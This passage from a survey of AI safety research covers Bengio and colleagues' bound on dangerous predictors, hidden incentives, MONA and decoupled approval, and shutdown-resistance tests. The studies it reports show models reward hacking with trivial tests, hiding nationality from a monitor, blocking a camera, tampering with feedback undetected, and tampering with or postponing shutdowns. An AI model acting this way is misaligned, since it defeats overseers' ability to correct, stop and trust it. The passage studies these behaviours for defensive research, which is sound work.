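$$P(\text{predictor is dangerous}) \;\leq\; C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$$

*R*<sub>shell</sub> is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any of these groups at random initialisation, before any training. *C*<sub>bad</sub> is an upper limit on how many times training can multiply that share within a group. For example, if at most one predictor in a billion were dangerous at any level of loss, and training could multiply this share by at most a thousand, the chance of getting a dangerous one would be at most one in a million. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. Bengio and colleagues say neither factor can be computed directly in practice.

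The proof is short once the two factors are defined, so the argument depends on whether both are small. Bengio and colleagues expect *R*<sub>shell</sub> to be small for harms that require many coordinated mistakes. In their example, the predictor checks a mental-health chatbot's replies. To do severe harm to 100 users over 100 critical replies each, it would have to pass 10,000 harmful replies as safe. If one predictor in a hundred made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 1 in 10<sup>20,000</sup>.

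They stress that the theorem doesn't assume independence and that the figure only gives a sense of scale. That sense is probably misleading, because a predictor that had learned one false rule, such as that encouraging replies are always harmless, could make thousands of these mistakes together. They concede something similar in their appendix, where they say that dangerous predictors can stop being rare if harmful errors lie along directions in which the predictor can vary widely with little increase in loss. Whether harmful errors do lie along such directions depends on how neural networks generalise, which can't be determined by counting possible mistakes.

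Consequence-invariant training is relevant to *C*<sub>bad</sub>. If nothing in training rewards a predictor for what its answers bring about, training does not directly favour the dangerous members of a group. It could favour them only by accident, if they shared some feature that training does respond to. Bengio and colleagues think such accidents will be limited, and the theorem assumes that they are. This seems more plausible than the same assumption about a system trained on results, where harmful methods are rewarded if they work. But an accidental link could still be likely. A simple rule that is mostly right could be easy to learn and also wrong in exactly the cases that matter.

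They suggest that researchers could test the claim that *R*<sub>shell</sub> is small by training many predictors, searching for dangerous ones at similar levels of loss and counting them. Finding many would refute the claim, but finding none wouldn't confirm it, especially at low levels of loss, which a randomly initialised network would almost never reach.

A weaker result does not depend on the limit on *C*<sub>bad</sub>. With enough computation, the predictor approaches the honest posterior, so the system eventually becomes as safe as the posterior would be. Both arguments assume that the posterior is safe enough when combined with the harm check. This assumption needs its own justification, because the answers in a long series could each pass the check and still do serious harm together.

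### What the argument leaves out

Bengio and colleagues set out requirements for converting the training data but don't provide a finished algorithm. That is a large omission, because the conversion program would have to sort most of human writing into facts and reports, and its mistakes would enter the evidence directly. They also rule out starting from an existing language model, though they think experiments that fine-tune one on converted data could be informative. They don't report training a predictor of this kind. Lu and Bengio likewise describe design requirements, and recommend surrounding the predictor with independent checks, monitoring and limits on what the system can access.

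The safety argument covers only harm that comes from hidden goals in the predictor. It doesn't cover errors caused by too little data or computation, or harm done by people using accurate answers. A person planning to start a bank run could ask which rumour would work best, and an honest predictor would answer well. The harm check might catch this if the designers had listed bank runs as a harm. Bengio and colleagues leave that list to the designers and say that a definition of harm able to withstand determined optimisation would arguably solve the whole alignment problem. Their argument also excludes attacks in which someone chooses the prior or the data so that the posterior itself leads to harm, and cases where several predictors affect one another.

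The largest case this doesn't cover is an agent built on top of the predictor. Suppose engineers write an outer program that uses the predictor to control the office heating system. The predictor's honest estimate is that locking the employee out would make a warm room more likely, and it gains nothing if that happens. But if the outer program picks whichever plan is most likely to succeed, it will lock the employee out. The harm check prevents this only if the designers counted a locked door as a harm and set the threshold low enough. The outer program therefore still needs an objective that excludes the influence its designers don't want.

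## Training on approval instead of results, and what trained systems do

Suppose engineers give the office heating system an objective with no credit for influencing the employee. They train fifty copies, run each in an office for a month and keep the five with the warmest rooms. A copy that happens to keep people away from the window has a good chance of being selected, even though the written objective never rewarded doing so. A system's *training signal* is all the information that determines how training changes it, and here it includes the room temperatures. Consequence-invariant training, which Bengio and colleagues require for their predictor, would rule out such selection. For agents that act in the world, researchers have tried more limited changes to the signal.

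### Incentives that a training method can expose

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, showed that changing the training method, without changing the performance measure, can make a learner start to exploit its own influence. They call an incentive *hidden* when some behaviour would improve a learner's performance but the learner acts as if it wouldn't. They studied a learner's incentive to change the data it will later receive. For example, a recommender scored on predicting clicks can do better by understanding its users, or by driving away the ones who are hard to predict.

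In one test, a program predicts two random numbers in each round. Both average 0, so predicting 0 for each is best for that round. But if the program predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly 0 in the next round, so a bad prediction in one round makes the next round easier to predict.

In the other test, an agent repeatedly chooses whether to cooperate or defect, and its reward also depends on what it chose last time.

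| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting raises the present reward by 0.5 but lowers the next one by 1. An agent that ignores later rewards should always defect, which earns it −0.5 per round, while an agent that always cooperates earns 0.

Under ordinary training with no credit for later rewards, learners almost never exploited these effects. Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, which trains many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. Each learner still got no credit for later rewards, but those that cooperated had higher scores when the copying took place, so cooperation spread. In the other test, programs learned to make bad predictions that helped them later. Large populations and frequent copying made both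 results more likely.

Cooperation also arose without copying. In three out of five runs, agents trained by Q-learning with no weight on later rewards cooperated 80–90% of the time. An agent that tends to repeat its last action mostly gets a reward of 0 when it cooperates, because it usually cooperated the time before, and −0.5 when it defects, because it usually defected the time before. It can therefore estimate that cooperating is about as good as defecting. This resembles managing the news, because cooperating now is evidence of having cooperated last time but can't change what happened then. Giving later rewards no weight makes the objective myopic, but training on it may not produce a myopic agent.

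Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender whose users grew more interested in whatever it showed them, and used it less if they disliked the top article. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests more and the mix of users faster. The extra change appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate, so tests on a weak system could miss an incentive that a stronger version would act on.

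Their proposed fix, *context swapping*, rotates learners among several copies of the environment, so that when a learner gives up immediate reward, the benefit goes to whichever learner comes next. This brought results in both tests back to nearly normal, although some small populations with frequent copying still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Context swapping failed in the news simulation and in a later simulation by Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, who had more success with a path-specific objective.

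### Replacing results with forecasts

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA* (short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), train an agent on each step separately and replace the step's later results in the score with an overseer's forecast of how useful the step will be. The method is meant to prevent *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent gets a high score through a multi-step plan that its designers wouldn't want if they understood it.

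Ordinary reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by rewarding its actions, teaches it to choose the action *a*<sub>t</sub> that maximises

$$r(s_t,a_t) + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=1}^{T-t}\gamma^k\, r(s_{t+k},a_{t+k})\right]$$

Here *r* is the reward for one step, *s*<sub>t</sub> is the state at step *t*, *T* is the last step and γ is the discount for delay. The sum gives the action credit for all the rewards that follow it. With MONA, the agent maximises only

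$$r^{I}(s_t,a_t) + r^{A}(s_t,a_t)$$

where *r*<sup>I</sup> is the immediate reward and *r*<sup>A</sup> is the overseer's approval, a forecast of how much the action improves the agent's later prospects.

Suppose that at nine o'clock the heating system can either start the heater or move a desk lamp next to the thermometer. At eleven it can switch on the lamp. It earns 10 if the thermometer reads 20 °C at noon, which happens on 80% of mornings with the heater and on every morning with the lamp. Ordinary training therefore gives starting the heater a value of 8 and moving the lamp a value of 10. With MONA, an engineer scores the nine o'clock step without seeing what follows. She gives the heater 8 and the lamp 0, because she can't see how moving the lamp would help. The method's main attraction is that she doesn't need to suspect a trick.

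Farquhar and colleagues use the directed-path test to compare the incentives of an ordinary agent and a MONA agent. The ordinary agent can have an instrumental control incentive on every later state and reward. The MONA agent can have one only on the present state, the immediate reward and the approval, because no path runs from its action through a later state to its score. Hudson's corrigibility transformation also scores an action by a forecast, but the agent makes the forecast itself, so a plan that only the agent understands could score well. The same plan would get no credit under MONA.

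The overseer can be a person or a model trained on people's judgments. It can even be a research team, since training can wait for a slow answer. The approval must not depend on the observed results of the agent's action.

### Tests, loans and a camera

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three settings designed to encourage multi-step reward hacking. The first two used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model from 2024. In each setting, ordinary training and MONA used the same rewards for individual steps, but only ordinary training passed later rewards back to earlier steps.

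In the programming setting, the model wrote ten tests for a problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model checked that the tests were correct but not that they covered the problem. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests. For a problem about sorting a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list already in order, and then code that returned the list unchanged. The model trained with MONA scored lower on its own tests but did better on separate, more thorough ones. The researchers had told the model to be a bad programmer so that training could improve it, and they think this subtly affected what it learned.

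In the loan setting, the model summarised an application without mentioning nationality, then accepted or rejected the applicant from the summary alone. The researchers had set up the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while income minus expenses predicted it only 70% of the time. A right answer earned 1 and a wrong one lost 1, so the best average score without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. Ordinary training produced higher scores, which means the summaries were conveying nationality indirectly. Average penalties from a monitor that looked for mentions of nationality stayed below 0.002 out of 1. When the researchers changed only the nationality on each application, the ordinary model's score fell sharply, while MONA's stayed at about 0.4.

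The monitor may not have taught the model to hide what it was doing. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the ordinary model still conveyed nationality without mentioning it. They think the model already tended not to mention nationality before this training, and that this tendency shaped which strategies it tried.

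The third setting was a small grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent earned 1 for each box it pushed into the hole, and the episode ended when a camera detected a box going in. The designers wanted only one box in the hole, but the agent could earn more by first using a box to block the camera. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) recalculated the rates from the published data. The ordinary agent blocked the camera and collected the extra reward in 91.5% of cases, and the agent trained with MONA never did. Farquhar and colleagues also started from an agent that always used this trick, and training it with MONA removed the behaviour, so MONA does more than keep an agent from discovering the trick.

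The researchers also built a fourth setting, an auction in which they expected ordinary training to teach two agents to collude. The agents explored collusion but never settled on it, and ended up behaving much as they did under MONA. So ordinary training doesn't always find a profitable strategy, even when researchers expect it to.

### What the forecasts cost

The overseer's forecasts limit how well MONA can perform. Farquhar and colleagues prove that it finds the best policy if the overseer perfectly forecasts what an optimal agent would achieve after each step. If the forecasts instead assume that an expert will take over after the present step, the agent gets at least as much reward as the expert. It can get more because it chooses the action with the best forecast at every step.

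The agent misses good plans that its overseer can't appreciate. In a 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol, the Go program AlphaGo played a move that experts at first took for a mistake and later admired. An overseer scoring that move in advance would probably have given it a low score. Farquhar and colleagues therefore recommended against using MONA for the systems of January 2025, when they thought people could still detect and fix most reward hacking. They see MONA as preparation for systems whose plans people can't evaluate.

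Most of the grid experiments used forecasts computed from the intended behaviour, which real overseers wouldn't have. Heath replaced these forecasts with approval learned from limited data. His best agent never cheated, but it did the intended task in only 11.9% of cases. An agent that does very little will rarely cheat, so the rate of reward hacking is hard to interpret without the rate of success. These were short pilot runs, and more data or training might improve the result.

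Designers can also let the agent plan a few steps ahead and use approval for what comes after. In the grid, a longer horizon made up for poor forecasts, but agents cheated again when the horizon was too long. When cheating required more boxes to block the camera, agents could safely plan further ahead. An engineer who doesn't know how many steps the simplest way to cheat takes has to guess which horizon is safe.

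### When the agent can change its feedback

MONA gives the heating system no reason to move the lamp at nine. But if a cleaner has left the lamp next to the thermometer, the system can still gain by switching it on at eleven, because the trick then takes only one step and the noon reading counts as that step's own reward.

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) dealt with this problem before MONA, in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*. Their agents also learned from approval and got no credit for later rewards. At each step, the agent drew two actions independently from its current policy. It carried out one and the overseer scored the other, to keep an action from distorting its own score. Training then made the scored action more or less likely.

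Suppose a warehouse robot can either work, which its overseer scores at 1, or press a button, which she scores at 0. Pressing the button adds 5 to whatever score the robot receives at that step. If she scores the action it carries out, working earns 1 and pressing earns 5, so the robot learns to press.

Now suppose the robot draws two actions and presses the button on 20% of steps. The button adds an average of 5 × 0.2 = 1 to every score, whichever action the overseer is judging. Working therefore averages 2 and pressing averages 1. In general, the average score for an action *k* is

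$$\mathbb{E}[\text{score} \mid k] = \delta(k) + \mathbb{E}[c]$$

where δ(*k*) is the overseer's true approval of *k*, and *c* is the distortion caused by the action the robot carried out. Because the robot draws the two actions independently, the average distortion is the same for every *k*. Working stays ahead by 1 however often the robot presses the button.

Uesato and colleagues tested this in a three-dimensional game in which agents collected apples. The game stored their feedback as the distance between two blocks, which the agents could push or throw. The table gives the main results, with tampering measured as the share of episodes in which the stored feedback differed greatly from the true feedback.

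| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rewards | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary rewards, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action carried out | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Rewards the agent couldn't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent in the last row had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6% was probably accidental. Decoupled approval matched that rate. In a version based on Q-learning, decoupling reduced tampering from 26% to 12%. The detector had worked well on an agent that hadn't trained against it, but the agent trained against it learned to tamper undetected in 46% of episodes.

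Most of the improvement came from training on approval alone, before decoupling was added. These agents tampered when they came across the blocks while collecting apples, but didn't go looking for them. The heating system likewise uses a lamp that somebody else has moved. Uesato and colleagues warn that this advantage depends on the task. In a job where one action can do a lot of damage, an agent may come across many chances to tamper without looking for them.

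The approval scores came from a network trained on the true rewards, so the simulated overseer judged actions very well. A person would make more mistakes. Decoupling stops an agent from benefiting by altering the scores, but it doesn't correct scores that were wrong to begin with.

### Influence through the overseer

Approval can still unintentionally depend on results. An overseer who finds a loan summary hard to judge might show it to a separate copy of the model, let that copy make the loan decision, and approve the summary if the decision is right. Farquhar and colleagues tried this with a copy that was kept fixed during training. Once again, the model being trained learned to convey nationality in its summaries, because that helped the copy decide correctly. MONA had removed the model's incentive to coordinate with its own later steps, but this kind of approval rewarded it for influencing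 the copy.

They think the safest overseer forecasts how the overseer would finish the task and approves only steps that would help with that. This limits the agent to plans the overseer could carry out. But they expect it will often be better for the overseer to judge how useful a step would be to the agent, without watching what the agent does next. Overseers could also ask better forecasters, such as traders in a prediction market, but a trader might notice the nationality hidden in a loan summary, correctly predict a high score and not mention the reason. The overseer would then reward the trick without knowing about it.

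Overseers need to see some results to learn how to forecast, but those results can also be used to choose between overseers. If a company trains agents under ten overseers and keeps the overseer whose agents earn the most money, it has restored the kind of selection that Krueger and colleagues warned about. Over many rounds, this would favour overseers who approve steps that lead to profitable tricks, even if each agent trained only on forecasts. Bengio and colleagues' rule against selecting models by results would have to cover the choice of overseer too.

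The agent can also influence the overseer directly. Its score includes approval for the current step, so it gains by making that step look better than it is. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA can't prevent this, and give the example of chatbots that tell users what they want to hear. Asking the agent to explain each step may help the overseer see why it is useful, but it also gives the agent more opportunity to mislead the overseer.

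Decoupled approval helps only if the distortion affects all scores equally. The warehouse robot's button affected them equally, but persuasion usually doesn't. If the robot convinces its overseer that pressing the button is good for the business, she will raise her score for pressing and leave her score for working alone. Independent draws don't cancel that difference. Farquhar and colleagues advise keeping steps small enough for the overseer to judge each one accurately, and improving her judgment by other means. The overseer then has to spot a bad step instead of a bad plan, which is easier, though how much easier depends on the task.

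MONA also removes only the incentives created by its own stage of training. A language model already has habits from earlier training, which may include pursuing goals that the new signal never rewards. Engineers therefore also have to test what trained models do.

### Language models that receive an order to stop

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research tested whether language models would allow themselves to be shut down while working on maths problems. Three of the thirteen models usually kept working, and some models tampered with the shutdown mechanism so that they could finish. According to ScienceAlert, models resisted even when explicitly told to allow the shutdown, and the researchers think the most likely cause is a drive to complete the assigned task, not a wish to survive.

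Clearer instructions later ended the resistance in the same environment. *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* attributes the original behaviour to ambiguous instructions in a setting with conflicting goals, but doesn't claim that the new wording would always work. Resistance might return in a modified environment, or appear occasionally over many more runs.

*ShutdownMod* tests agents during a wider range of work. It used 50 tasks or recorded sessions from each of three collections: SWE-bench Verified (bugs in real software projects), Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks), and SWE-chat (developers working with AI agents). Each test gave a model one recording with one of six shutdown messages inserted at one of ten points. Across seven models, this made 63,000 tests. The messages ranged from a plain request to stop to a warning that the agent had nearly used up its budget.

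The agent could stop, postpone the shutdown, refuse it or ask to verify that the message came from the authorised operator. The researchers counted postponing, refusing and carrying on with the task as failures to comply. These made up 0.8% of responses on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat. They also ran a version with no authorised operator and no way to check the message. The table compares the two versions on the collections where the researchers tried both.

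| Model | SWE-bench, with check | SWE-bench, without | Terminal-Bench, with check | Terminal-Bench, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9% | 8.7% | 11.7% | 47.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6% | 16.0% | 8.5% | 6.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3% | 11.0% | 3.9% | 29.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6% | 6.7% | 1.1% | 4.0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 3.7% |
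| Fable 5 | 0.1% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 23.0% |

The instructions that came with the check made a large difference for most models. They let an agent confirm the sender, named the operator it should trust, and listed the actions it could take. The comparison can't separate the effects of these. In 77% of the failures without a check, the agent went on with its task without saying it would postpone or refuse.

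Some of those agents may have been right to ignore a message they couldn't verify. The researchers also hid an unauthorised shutdown message in files and query results that agents read while they worked. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 cases and Grok 4.6 in 15, while Fable 5 stopped once and Qwen 3.8 27B never did. A model that nearly always stops when asked may therefore also obey shutdown messages from people with no authority to send them.

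### Three explanations for carrying on

The models may resist because training has given them a goal. Developers often train agents by rewarding finished tasks, which could teach an agent to value finishing above obeying an order to stop. A goal of surviving would also lead to resistance. Alternatively, the models may be confused about what the instructions mean, which of them takes priority or who sent them. They may also be imitating human writing, as Bengio and colleagues warned, such as stories about machines that refuse to be switched off.

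Some results in *ShutdownMod* suggest that the models were confused. On Terminal-Bench, 38.6% of the responses that failed to comply called the message suspicious. Most of these came from Qwen, and few used the available check. On SWE-chat, in 18.5% of the responses that failed to comply, the agent agreed to stop but chose the action for postponing. Some models also took the budget warning as a reason to hurry and finish.

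However, confusion about the sender can't explain all the failures. On SWE-chat, 60.8% of failures came after a check had confirmed that the message was genuine. In one test, Kimi K3 confirmed a scheduled shutdown and then postponed it because it hadn't yet submitted a finished repair. On SWE-bench, the failure rate rose from 0.3% to 1.2% later in the recordings, and from 1.6% to 6.1% for DeepSeek. This would make sense if models resist more when they are close to finishing. But on Terminal-Bench the rate peaked at 4.5% in the middle and fell to 1.9% at the end, so being close to finishing doesn't always have this effect.

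Telling the agent that the requesting team had cancelled the task produced the fewest failures in all three collections. This fits a goal of finishing tasks better than a goal of surviving, because cancelling the task removes the reason to finish it but not a reason to survive. The evidence is weak because that message also differed from the others in wording and didn't explicitly tell the agent to shut down.

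The reasons models give are weak evidence too. On SWE-bench, 52.1% of the responses that failed to comply gave no reason. The researchers used another model to label the reasons in the rest, and they don't treat the labels as evidence of motives. Models may also behave differently if they recognise a test. Two AI judges rated how likely each transcript was to come from an evaluation. The SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench transcripts averaged 0.95 and 0.98, while the SWE-chat transcripts averaged 0.79, close to the 0.81 for transcripts of real use.

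Researchers could separate the explanations by changing one feature of the situation at a time. For example, following Ward and colleagues' test of intention, they could guarantee that another agent will finish the task after the shutdown. An agent that resisted only to get the task done would then have no reason to resist, whereas one that wanted to survive still would. If confusion were the cause, resistance should disappear under many clear wordings of the instructions, including in environments that nobody had used to develop those wordings. If models were imitating stories, resistance should depend on how closely the situation resembles a story, even when the task and instructions stay the same.

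It would also help to test the same model before and after its developers train it on task results. If resistance appeared only afterwards, that would suggest the model learned a goal from that training. Resistance already present beforehand would more likely come from imitation, though later training could still strengthen it. The two can also mix, as in the loan experiment, where a habit the model already had influenced what it learned from the rewards.

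*ShutdownMod* covers only whether an agent stops after it receives a shutdown message. An agent that persuaded its operator never to send one would pass every test. The researchers also gave the agents their goals in the prompt, as Hudson did with language models, so the results may not apply to goals that a model acquires in training.

Researchers could test whether approval-based training reduces resistance to shutdown by training two copies of one model on the same long tasks. One copy would be rewarded for results, and the other only according to an overseer's forecasts for each step. Both would take the same shutdown tests, including some in which they could prevent the shutdown order from being sent. If resistance comes from rewarding finished tasks, the copy trained on forecasts should resist less, provided the overseer doesn't approve of steps that make the agent harder to stop. If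 both copies resisted equally, the cause would more likely be their earlier training or the instructions.
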